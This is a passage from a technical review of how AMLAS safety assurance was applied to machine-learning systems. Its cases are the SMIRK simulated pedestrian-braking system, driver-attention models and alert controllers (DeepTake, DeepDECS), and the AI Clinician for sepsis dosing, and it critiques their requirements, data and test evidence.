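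Finally, Paterson and colleagues recommend monitoring the deployed system both online and offline so that the requirements and the verification evidence remain valid throughout its life. In online monitoring, the car compares the detector's performance with its requirements while driving and switches to another component or mode if necessary. Measuring fog while driving is feasible, but counting missed stop signs is much harder because the car has no labels to compare its detections with and would need another source, such as a map of known signs. In offline monitoring, people look for wider changes on the roads or in the organisation that make the original requirements unsuitable.

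## An independent build in simulation: the SMIRK emergency braking system

SMIRK is an experimental driver-assistance system that brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. The Swedish research institute RISE developed it with engineers from Semcon, Infotiv, QRTECH and Combitech. The team released the code and a safety case for the machine-learning component. The car, the road and the pedestrians exist only in a commercial driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC.

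Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, describe what they believe is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who did not write it. They trained a real model, measured its performance and worked through all six stages, which neither of the York driving examples did. They also invited the York developers to run an interactive workshop on the method. SMIRK is therefore good evidence that an outside team can apply AMLAS with some coaching, but weaker evidence that the written guidance is enough on its own.

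### Radar, camera and safety cage

SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead of the car, and a program calculates the time to collision from their relative speed. If that time is less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector. The detector is YOLOv5s, a small neural network with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers. It belongs to the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which locates and classifies objects in a single pass over the image.

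If the detector finds a pedestrian, a "safety cage" checks whether the object resembles the training data. The main part of the cage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image (here by almost 97%) and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly, so the cage rejects an object if the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels exceeds 0.004. A few simple rules also reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes, SMIRK brakes with full force; otherwise it leaves the driver in control.

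The team switched the autoencoder off for objects less than 10 metres away because it could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at close range. They also adopted the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", under which an object that the cage has rejected stays rejected. This suits scenarios with one object at a time, but if the cage wrongly rejects a pedestrian at 40 metres, the system still won't brake when the pedestrian is 20 metres away.

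### One pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. There are no parked cars that could hide the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete a whole safety case.

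SMIRK's developers combined AMLAS with ISO 21448, usually known as SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality). SOTIF deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a detector that fails to recognise a person in unusual clothes, whereas the older automotive standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. Under SOTIF, developers specify the system, analyse its risks and change the design if a risk is unacceptable. They then test the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

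After some prototyping, the SMIRK team used SOTIF to analyse the hazards and write a first set of system requirements. From then on they followed SOTIF and AMLAS in parallel. The SOTIF hazard analysis justified the requirements allocated to the machine-learning component, which a SACE case would do in York's own scheme. Borg and colleagues found the two processes compatible and complementary, with SOTIF covering the sensors, software and brakes together and AMLAS specifying the evidence for the machine-learning component.

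The search for unknown hazards fitted the project less well. The team defined only scenarios they could script in the simulator, and came closest to exploring when they randomly varied the numbers in their test scenarios by up to 10%. This can reveal speeds or distances to which the system is sensitive, but it cannot produce a kind of event that nobody thought of.

### From a missed pedestrian to a 7% limit

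The hazard analysis identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because a driver who is paying attention can still brake. The driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

One system safety requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" part leads to the first ML safety requirement, that the component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is below four seconds. The four-second threshold comes from an earlier research system, and the team checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds. It needs about 24 metres to stop if it decelerates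 at 8 m/s², which is typical of hard braking on a dry road.

The team then required the component to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in no more than 7% of images. The justification for this limit is thin. The 7% is the complement of the 93% accuracy required within 80 metres, a figure taken from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated the 93% empirically, in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Such tests can show that a detector can reach 93%, but not that a car with that detector is safe enough.

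As in the stop-sign example, a limit per image is also a poor measure of the hazard. The car has almost three seconds before it must start braking, so at ten images a second the detector has about 28 chances to spot a pedestrian. If it missed 7% of images at random, it would miss five in a row less than twice in a million attempts, so the main danger is a pedestrian whom it misses repeatedly.

Another requirement addresses this. In 99% of five-image sequences, the component must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. The team adapted this requirement from Gauerhof and colleagues, whose camera recorded 30 images a second, so five images took a sixth of a second. In SMIRK they take half a second, and a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres in that time.

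Twenty data requirements follow, grouped under the four AMLAS headings. A table in the safety case links them to the ML safety requirements. It links the 7% limit only to the requirement that the data include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. It marks the five-image requirement as unrelated to any of the data requirements. This is hard to accept, because a detector is most likely to miss someone repeatedly if nobody in the training data looked similar.

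The team chose the pedestrian types for the ODD from the simulator's catalogue of objects instead of observing traffic. The catalogue contains boys, male road workers and adults in several styles of clothing, but no girls or female road workers.

In the final tests, the detector alone missed pedestrians in 165 of 92,592 images within 50 metres, or 0.18%. With the safety cage, the number rose to 2,927, or 3.2%. Both rates meet the 7% limit. The full SMIRK system braked in all 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian but still hit the pedestrian in two.

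### Eight people and five grey shapes

The team generated all the images with scripts, and the simulator supplied exact labels. Each of eight human figures acted out 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians. In 560 of the 616, the figure crossed the road from the left or right, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it moved along the road, towards the car or away from it. Another 100 scenarios showed a grey sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road. The car stood still throughout, so the images don't show the pitching motion or changing background of a real drive.

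To avoid testing the detector on figures it had already seen, the team divided the data by figure:

- The development data contain a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes, a businessman and the cylinder.
- The internal test data (139,526 images) contain a casually dressed woman, a man in business-casual clothes, the sphere and the cone.
- The verification data (208,884 images) contain a businesswoman, a boy, a construction worker, the cube and the pyramid.

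This is a sensible precaution with so few figures, but it leaves the development data with no children or construction workers. The three sets meet the requirement to include every type of pedestrian only when combined. However, the 2021 guidance applies that requirement to each set, and the safety case claims that all three are sufficient.

The team also compared the figures with Swedish accident statistics. Children make up 12.5% of the data and 12% of pedestrian deaths, men 50% and 57%, and women 37.5% and 31%. The team deliberately raised the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias. The data percentages again describe the whole collection, not just the part that trained the detector.

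### Results on the verification data

Engineers from Infotiv, who had taken no part in developing the model, led the verification. The results for the main requirements were as follows:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
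| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK met the position requirement, with a largest error of 12.8 centimetres against a limit of 50. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements when the cage is on. However, the five-image requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, while the test used a limit of 3%. With the cage on, 2.3% failed, so SMIRK missed the requirement as written. Without the cage, it meets that requirement but produces twice the permitted number of false positives, so neither version meets every requirement.

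The misses also cluster within sequences. With the cage on, SMIRK missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were scattered at random, only about 0.4% of the five-image sequences would contain more than one, rather than the observed 2.3%.

The team also reported results for particular groups of images, or slices. The table gives the share of pedestrians that SMIRK found in the main ones:

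| Slice of the verification data | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Running | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Walking | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Cut off by the edge of the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Woman (businesswoman) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Man (construction worker) | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child (boy) | 93.9% | 93.6% |

Borg and colleagues treat children as the most troublesome slice of the data. Most of the children SMIRK missed were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover. Within 80 metres, SMIRK detected 99.4% of children even with the safety cage on.

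The construction worker looks like the more serious problem. Of the 2,762 misses the cage added, all within 50 metres, 2,546 were images of him, 203 of the boy and 13 of the businesswoman. The published tables do not give his miss rate within 50 metres, but their other figures imply 8% to 9%, above the 7% limit. The autoencoder was trained on three people in ordinary clothes, so it probably flagged his work clothes as unfamiliar.

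The 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together, so SMIRK still formally meets it. But another requirement is that the component shall identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, and road workers are part of the ODD. SMIRK's log of erroneous behaviour includes partly visible pedestrians, distant children and the cage's poor performance at close range, but not the construction worker.

### Two collisions that counted as passes

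For the system tests, the team varied the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. They used pairwise testing to reduce these to 25 scenarios, so that every pair of values, such as "child" and "far away", occurs at least once. They chose 13 more scenarios in the same way for the grey shapes, then repeated the tests with small random changes.

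SMIRK never braked for a shape, and in all 25 pedestrian scenarios it started braking at the first opportunity. Two of these scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second, or about 58 km/h.

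The short distance does not seem to explain the second result. At the braking rate assumed above, the car would have slowed to about 3 metres per second by the time it reached the runner. Either the brakes responded late or something went wrong in the simulation, and Borg and colleagues do not discuss which. Both collisions counted as passes, because the test criterion, like the system safety requirement, was that SMIRK should start braking.

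The sample of 25 encounters is also small. By the calculation applied earlier to stop signs, 25 successes in 25 independent trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. Only four of the scenarios involved the construction worker, so the tests could easily have missed his problem with the cage. Another four used the businessman from the training data.

### Three lessons about data and metrics

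Borg and colleagues draw three main lessons, and their own results illustrate each of them.

Simulator data limit the validity of the negative examples, the things the detector should not mistake for a pedestrian. On a real road these include dogs, postboxes and shadows, but the simulator contains only scripted objects, and its background hardly varies apart from moving clouds. About 2% of the development images showed no pedestrian, and only 0.23% showed the cylinder. The team found that the detector needed the cylinder images to learn to tell people from shapes.

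It still did not teach the detector much about other shapes. Judging by the totals for the internal test, about 1,000 images showed a sphere or a cone, and the detector alone reported a pedestrian in roughly two-thirds of them. The cage then rejected every shape. But a deer or a roadside statue might not be as easy to reject as a grey cone in a green field. Borg and colleagues say it remains an open question how to specify requirements for negative examples in synthetic data.

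The second lesson is that the metrics for object detection are unintuitive, so a project needs to train its own staff in them. SMIRK's tests count a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. If the overlap is smaller, the detection is a false positive, even when the box contains a real person. In one example, a pixel or so at the figure's lower edge greatly enlarged the true box, so a reasonable prediction scored only 0.3. Braking for that pedestrian would still have been right, so the team reserved the term "ghost braking" for errors of the whole system.

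Other published figures are also easy to misread. The "correct detections" in the first row of the results table are a share of all images, including some without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96.3%. The false positives are also a share of all images, about 97% of which contain a pedestrian, so the internal test's rate of 0.42% within 80 metres does not show how often the detector mistook a cone or a sphere for a person. With a shared understanding of the metrics, someone might have caught the discrepancy between the 1% and 3% limits.

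Standard benchmarks have a related weakness. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) criticises a common practice of selecting test pedestrians by visibility and pixel height, because it can exclude people in particular danger. The paper treats missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car as more significant than missing one in a distant crowd. SMIRK's separate limit for the nearest 50 metres follows the same reasoning, although the limit is generous.

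The third lesson concerns the score developers use to choose between versions of a model. YOLOv5 normally gives 10% of the weight to average precision at an overlap of 0.5 and 90% to the mean over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which favours models that draw tight boxes. The SMIRK team used only the 0.5 threshold, which is easier to interpret and puts more weight on detecting a person than on drawing a precise box. They considered adding factors such as fairness but preferred a simple score.

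Each of these choices determines which errors matter most, and Borg and colleagues conclude that the whole team has to agree on them. In their results, switching on the cage increased the number of missed pedestrians almost eighteenfold, but average precision within 50 metres fell only from 0.995 to 0.976, so a developer who looked only at that score might have thought the cage had almost no downside.

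### Thirty-four documents for one empty road

The SMIRK team produced all 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes. From one system safety requirement, they derived 12 requirements on the component and 20 on the data. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the two main specifications, first individually and then together, and the inspection of the requirements led to the addition of two on robustness. The journal article runs to 69 pages. Borg and colleagues conclude that the safety case is large even for a very restricted ODD.

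They do not report how many hours it took, but the funding gives an upper limit. *SMILE III Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems* (2022), published by the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, lists a grant of SEK 6,128,303 from the agency for April 2020 to March 2022. Industry contributed an equal share, so the total was probably about SEK 12 million. This also paid for developing SMIRK and for research on the safety cage. Much of the work would not need repeating for a second system, but a wider ODD would multiply the data and tests needed.

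The safety case covers only the machine learning. RISE states in the project's code repository that the team assumed compliance with ISO 26262 and did not assure external tools. A manufacturer would have to demonstrate that compliance and assure the tools.

The project also faced legal and practical obstacles. The industrial partners were very reluctant to endorse anything that might imply liability, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can completely stall such a project. The team removed most of the record of which partner had done what, and added disclaimers restricting SMIRK to simulators. Removing that record is a poor fit for a method that relies on traceable evidence, and they accept that the compromise weakens the validity of their work. The team also struggled to find a long-term host for 185 GB of data until the non-profit AI Sweden agreed to take it.

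### Is the evidence sufficient?

Borg and colleagues say they show how to provide sufficient evidence that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe within its ODD. AI Sweden's *SMIRK Dataset* goes further and calls the argument and the 34 artefacts "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals.

The full argument is in the appendix to the preprint *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, by Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022). It includes the claims that the data are sufficient and that the test platform represents the platform on which SMIRK operates. The second claim is true almost by definition, since SMIRK operates only in the simulator that produced its training and test images. The verification log cited as evidence for this claim covers the metrics, the slices and the independence of the testers, but contains no comparison of the simulator with a real camera or road.

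The appendix adapts the AMLAS diagrams carefully, but the final argument for each stage is little more than a list of documents. Readers can find the evidence but have to work out for themselves why it should be enough. The claim about continued safety in operation rests largely on the cage, which protects against ghost braking but causes most of the missed pedestrians within 50 metres.

The main problem for use in a real car is that the training and test data come from the same simulator. If the simulator draws people too cleanly or makes them all walk in the same way, both sets contain the error and the test cannot reveal it. More images from the same simulator would not help. The verification data provide only three cases, not 208,884, for judging whether the detector recognises people it has never seen, and the system as a whole had trouble with one of them.

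The radar is similarly simplified. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and every shape has the signature of a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the system test results. They also found in earlier work that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators. Repeating the tests in a second simulator would therefore have been a useful check, and they recommend it for future research.

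SMIRK's developers acknowledge, as a threat to validity, that they have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle. In response, they point out that companies were closely involved for years and found the work relevant, and that interest in combining synthetic and natural images is growing. They expect the requirements to carry over, and the data management and deployment stages to change the most.

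This is a fair defence of the project's relevance, but it does not show that the evidence applies to real roads. Much of that evidence, including the data behind every test score, comes from the stages they expect to change. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes virtual tests as a fast and safe way to cover many scenarios, but requires track or road tests to validate and complement them. SMIRK has had no such tests, and RISE forbids its use in real vehicles.

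The claim of sufficiency is closer to being justified within the simulator, but the missed five-image requirement, the construction worker and the unexplained collision all count against it. Outsiders can find these problems because the team published its requirements, scripts and results in detail. That openness may be the project's most useful contribution, since a company's private safety case could contain the same problems without outsiders noticing.

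### SMIRK's data in city traffic

Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) extended SMIRK's data in *PCICF* to classify how groups of pedestrians cross a road. They considered the original data not representative enough of a city junction, because each scene contains only one pedestrian, so they created MoreSMIRK, which has 104 crossing patterns and up to three people from each side. The original safety case excluded cities, so this is not a flaw in it, but it shows how little of ordinary traffic the ODD covers.

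They then matched these patterns with 158 real crossings filmed in Canada. For a single pedestrian, their program chose the right pattern in 85% of left-to-right crossings and 80% of right-to-left ones. Most errors involved distant pedestrians whom it failed to detect or filter correctly. In one video, it counted a person printed on the side of a tram as a pedestrian. Gu and colleagues note that MoreSMIRK's synthetic figures and fixed background reduce such false detections. They reused SMIRK's images but not its safety case, so their work does not test whether the AMLAS argument could be extended to a city.

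## Simulator and road experiments on driver attention and perception

SMIRK's hazard analysis assumed that an attentive driver could brake if the system missed a pedestrian. SafeSCAD, a project of the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and York, ran an experiment on whether drivers stay attentive while a car drives itself, and used the data to design a system that alerts distracted drivers. Of two other driving demonstrators, SAX dealt with cars that assess their own perception, and TIGARS with adapting existing engineering practice.

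SafeSCAD contributed to AMLAS. The University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* lists DeepCert, the fog-testing tool in the stop-sign example, among the project's publications. SafeSCAD's work on driver attention is also relevant to the verification and deployment stages, but the team did not present it as an AMLAS or SACE safety case. SAX and TIGARS published the work described below in early 2020, before York had released either method. Their work may have influenced the methods, but the only firm link is shared funding.

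### Seventeen drivers in a simulator

SafeSCAD concerns cars with Level 3 automation, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, start from a United Nations regulation for cars that keep to their lane automatically at up to 60 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, such a car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which can mean stopping in a motorway lane. They regard this manoeuvre as a last resort and want to alert drivers before they become too inattentive to respond.

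The system first has to estimate how a driver would respond. For this purpose, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020), in *DeepTake*, recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 through a university, but analysed data from only 17 because of problems with the sensor readings. Participants sat at a 30-inch monitor with a gaming steering wheel and wore eye-tracking glasses and a sensor for heart rate and sweating. The simulated car drove itself along a rural highway while they chatted, used a phone, read or did arithmetic. Over three drives, each person faced 18 correct alarms, 18 false alarms and 9 hazards without an alarm. Correct alarms sounded about 13 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

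DeepTake uses data from the ten seconds before each of these 45 situations. The inputs include gaze, pupil size, heart rate, the car's speed and position, the participant's current task, and questionnaire answers about stress and workload. Three small neural networks predict whether the driver will take over, how quickly and how well. The quality score depends on how far the car moves sideways. A driver who moves over by one lane to avoid the obstacle scores high, one who swerves further scores medium, and one who stays in the lane scores low.

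| Prediction | Classes | DeepTake's accuracy | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the driver takes over | Yes or no | 96% | 92% |
| Takeover time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Takeover quality | Low, medium or high | 83% | 82% |

Pakdamanian and colleagues count about two million observations, but these are sensor readings taken up to 256 times a second within the same ten-second windows. The study contains 765 takeover situations and 17 people, and the number of people matters most for predicting how well the network will work with a new driver. In cross-validation, they sensibly used each participant's data for either training or testing, never both. They also describe a random division of the data, and it is unclear whether they kept participants separate there too.

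The labels are also questionable because the published rules make no exception for false alarms. A participant who recognised a false alarm and ignored it would get the same label as one who failed to react to a real obstacle. One who took over after a false alarm and correctly stayed in the lane would score low for quality. The networks may therefore have learned partly to predict distrust of the alarms rather than inattention.

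DeepTake's slowest class is also very broad. Earlier studies that Pakdamanian and colleagues cite measured average takeover times as long as 19.8 seconds. DeepTake puts a driver who takes over in 6.1 seconds in the same class as one who takes 19.8 seconds, although at 60 km/h the car travels about 100 metres in the first case and 330 metres in the second.

Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that the simple simulator may have influenced how people behaved, and that DeepTake needs testing with real-world data. Even so, the experiment shows how people react to a system that is sometimes wrong, which a set of road images cannot show. It also found that takeovers depended on what people were doing beforehand. For example, reading on a tablet affected takeovers more than talking to a passenger did.

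### From error rates to alerts

An accuracy of 93% is little evidence of safety until the consequences of the errors are known. If the network classifies a distracted driver as attentive, the car fails to give a needed alert. The opposite error produces a needless alert. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) present DeepDECS, a method that accounts for both errors when designing the controller, the conventional software that switches the alerts on and off. Their network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive.

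DeepDECS first runs the network on test data and counts how often it gives each answer for each true state. It also applies up to two checks to every prediction. A prediction passes the confidence check if the network assigns its answer a probability of at least 0.8, after a correction for overconfidence. It passes the robustness check if a slight change to the input would not change the answer. The car can run both checks while driving, so their results are available to the controller.

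The counts give the probabilities that the method needs:

p(k′, v | k) = C_v[k, k′] / N_k

Here k is the true state, k′ is the network's output and v is the result of the checks. C_v[k, k′] is the number of test cases with that combination of k, k′ and v, and N_k is the number of test cases whose true state is k.

Calinescu and colleagues give a full set of counts for their other application, a mobile robot that predicts whether it will collide with a moving object. The test data contained 43,379 cases in which the robot was not on a collision course. The network predicted correctly in 25,095 (95%) of the 26,361 cases that passed the confidence check, and in 8,571 (50%) of the 17,018 that failed it. By the formula, the probability that such a case produces a correct answer that passes the check is 25,095/43,379, or 0.58, and the probability that it produces a correct answer that fails the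 check is 0.20.

The worked example in the paper instead gives 0.95 and 0.50, which are the accuracies within each group. Together with the matching error rates, they add up to two, but the formula requires a total of one. The software takes raw counts as input, so this may be only a mistake in the text.

The next step uses a Markov chain, a model consisting of possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. Engineers first write a version in which the controller has access to the driver's true state. DeepDECS then uses the probabilities above to produce a version in which the controller has access only to the network's output and the results of the checks. The true state still determines the risk in the model.

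Finally, a search program looks for good controllers, which are sets of rules for choosing alerts. The car has visual, acoustic and haptic (touch-based) alerts, and each can be on or off, so there are eight combinations. A controller picks one combination for each situation it can distinguish. For each candidate, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the expected risk and nuisance over a 45-minute journey. The search keeps controllers that score at most 100 for risk and at most 6,000 for nuisance, unless another controller does better on one score without doing worse on the other.

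For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues designed controllers on the assumption that the network was always right. None of these met both limits, even by their predicted scores. Those predictions were also inaccurate, because the scores changed once the model included the network's errors.

The confidence check gave much better trade-offs between risk and nuisance than the robustness check. Using both was only slightly better than using the confidence check alone, and it increased the time to check a prediction from a fraction of a millisecond to about 110 milliseconds. That delay is tolerable because the UN regulation allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable, but a manufacturer could reasonably leave out the robustness check.

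The method addresses a weakness in the stop-sign example, where the thresholds depended on a decision component that Paterson and colleagues left unspecified. With a model like this one, a team could raise the error rates until no controller met the limits, and derive an ML safety requirement from that point. Calinescu and colleagues did not do this, but they proved that if no controller can meet the limits with perfect perception, none can with a neural network. A team could therefore find out that its system requirements are unattainable before it collects any training data.

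### What the guarantee depends on

Calinescu and colleagues say their controllers are guaranteed to satisfy the requirements. The guarantee applies to the model, and several of the model's inputs are uncertain.

The designers assign a number to the risk of each situation and to the nuisance of each alert, and different numbers could favour a different controller. The limits of 100 and 6,000 have no physical units, and no hazard analysis connects them to an accident rate.

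The model also needs the rates at which drivers' attention changes over time and in response to alerts. In their 2021 paper, Calinescu and colleagues say these rates are much harder to determine than the controller's timing, and that existing experiments offer little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They suggest taking the rates from published studies, experiments or recordings from cars in use. DeepTake cannot fill this gap because it measured single takeovers, not whether a buzzer restores a driver's attention for the next ten minutes.

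They also planned to evaluate the complete system in the driving simulator. The risk and nuisance scores published in 2024 come from the model checker instead, so they do not measure how people would react to the controller's alerts. For example, some drivers might learn to ignore frequent alerts, which would make the real risk higher than calculated.

The error rates come from a quarter of the DeepTake data. If the team divided the data by takeover, that quarter contains about 190 takeovers. Three driver states and four combinations of check results make twelve groups, averaging 16 takeovers each. Even if the network made no mistakes in a group of 16, its true error rate there could be as high as 17%, by the same calculation as for the stop signs. DeepDECS treats the measured rates as the true ones, which is justified only for a very large test set. On Burton and Herd's scale, it models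 chance but not the limits of statistical confidence.

More data from the same simulator would narrow this margin but would still describe young people on a sunny rural highway with little traffic. The intended use in the 2021 paper was motorway driving by people of all ages. Calinescu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the test data represent the ODD. They give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that then has to work in snow.

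In partial defence, the 2021 paper argues that DeepTake is accurate enough for this purpose because the car can keep itself safe at all times, by stopping if necessary. On this view, a wrong prediction leads to an unnecessary stop or alert, but not to a crash. This is a reasonable way to limit what the network has to achieve, but the safety argument then depends on the minimum-risk manoeuvre, and someone would have to show in a SACE case that stopping in a motorway lane is safe enough.

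Later work tries to relax the assumption of fixed conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates a separate model of perception errors for each environmental condition, such as a type of weather, and combines it with models of the controller and the vehicle. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to inputs that change during operation. It updates the network, measures the errors again and designs a new controller. For driver attention, new labels would be hard to obtain, because the car can compare a prediction with the driver's actual response only when the driver has to take over.

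### Recognising unreliable perception on the road

Any such adaptation depends on noticing that conditions have changed. SAX (Sense-Assess-eXplain), a project of the Oxford Robotics Institute, aimed to give vehicles this ability in difficult real-world driving. In *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)* (2020), Gadd, De Martini and colleagues describe ongoing work on robots that use unconventional sensors alongside traditional ones, assess their own capabilities and explain those assessments causally. A survey, *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), lists studying weather conditions to find the limits of different sensors as one of the project's objectives.

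Driving in real weather can reveal problems that edited images, such as those with DeepCert's artificial fog, miss. For example, rain wets the lens and makes the asphalt reflect headlights. Rain may also affect a camera more than a radar. Sensor data has no labels during driving, so disagreement between two kinds of sensor is one of the few signs that one of them has become unreliable.

A safety case would need error rates for the self-assessment, most importantly how often the vehicle rates its perception as good when it is poor. A controller designed with DeepDECS could use the self-assessment in the same way as the confidence check, and become more cautious when the assessment is unfavourable. SAX's explanations could show an investigator which conditions the vehicle had linked to a drop in its performance.

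### Adapting existing assurance practice

The London company Adelard worked on TIGARS (*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*) with City, University of London, two Japanese universities and the Japanese company Witz. In the paper of the same name, Bloomfield and Khlaaf (2020) consider how existing safety engineering methods need to change for the first generation of autonomous vehicles. They base their assurance on Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), a framework that, like GSN, connects a safety claim to the evidence for it.

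The team's technical notes cover more than the testing of a trained model. The first part includes safety requirements, resilience, and the formal verification and static analysis of machine-learning systems. In the second part, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) discuss simulation, defence in depth, security and standards.

Several of these subjects concern faults that a labelled test set would not reveal. Static analysis examines program code without running it, and can find a memory error in the software around a neural network even if every test image produces the right answer. Security analysis considers an attacker who deliberately chooses inputs the testers did not. Defence in depth means adding layers of protection in case one fails, and SMIRK's safety cage shows why engineers have to test the layers together. A team using AMLAS would have to address these matters in the safety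 case for the whole vehicle.

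## Retrospective patient data: treatment recommendations for sepsis

The AI Clinician is a program that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A team at Imperial College London published it in 2018 and then worked with York to assess its safety using AMLAS. The main evidence comes from old hospital records because no simulator reproduces a septic patient well enough to explore dangerous doses. The driving projects, by contrast, could simulate their hazards. None of the studies below used the program to treat anyone, whereas the prostate-biopsy software in another York project is in live hospital use.

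### Learning doses from survival

Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that organs fail. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids, which increase the volume of blood, and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Both can do harm in excess. Surplus fluid accumulates in the body, and too much vasopressor can raise the pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the traditional approach is to aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), give fluids until they bring no further improvement, and add vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. But a single target does not suit every patient, and doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

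Without an agreed correct dose, nobody can label training examples as people label stop signs, so the AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the system's developers took the records of 17,083 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions in Boston. They divided each patient's data into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states, which are groups of similar sets of measurements. Each of the 25 possible actions combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. A policy assigns an action to every state. The reward is positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, and negative if not.

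The program has to work out how much each dose contributed to an outcome that came weeks later. Q-learning, the method the team used when it later retrained the model, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after action a in state s. For every recorded step, it corrects the estimate in the light of what followed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Repeated passes through the records carry the effect of survival or death back from a patient's last block to the first. The finished policy recommends the action with the highest Q in each state.

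The program learns only from what doctors did and never tests a dose itself, so its estimate for a dose they rarely gave to patients in a particular state is based on few patients. Its developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), present it in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* as a demonstration of how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations from intensive-care data.

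### Four scenarios defined by clinicians

The safety study is by Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. It began with a gap that York's Yan Jia had noticed. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), no fixed rule prevented the AI Clinician from making obviously dangerous decisions. The clinicians in the team could not say what the ideal dose was, but they could name doses that were clearly wrong. Using expert opinion and the medical literature, they defined four hazardous scenarios and looked for them at 984,269 decision points in the MIMIC-III records:

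| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points with this condition | Unsafe decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 (3.0%) | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 118,869 (12.1%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 (0.07%) | 356 (54%) |
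| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15 and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 (1.0%) | 3,517 (37%) |

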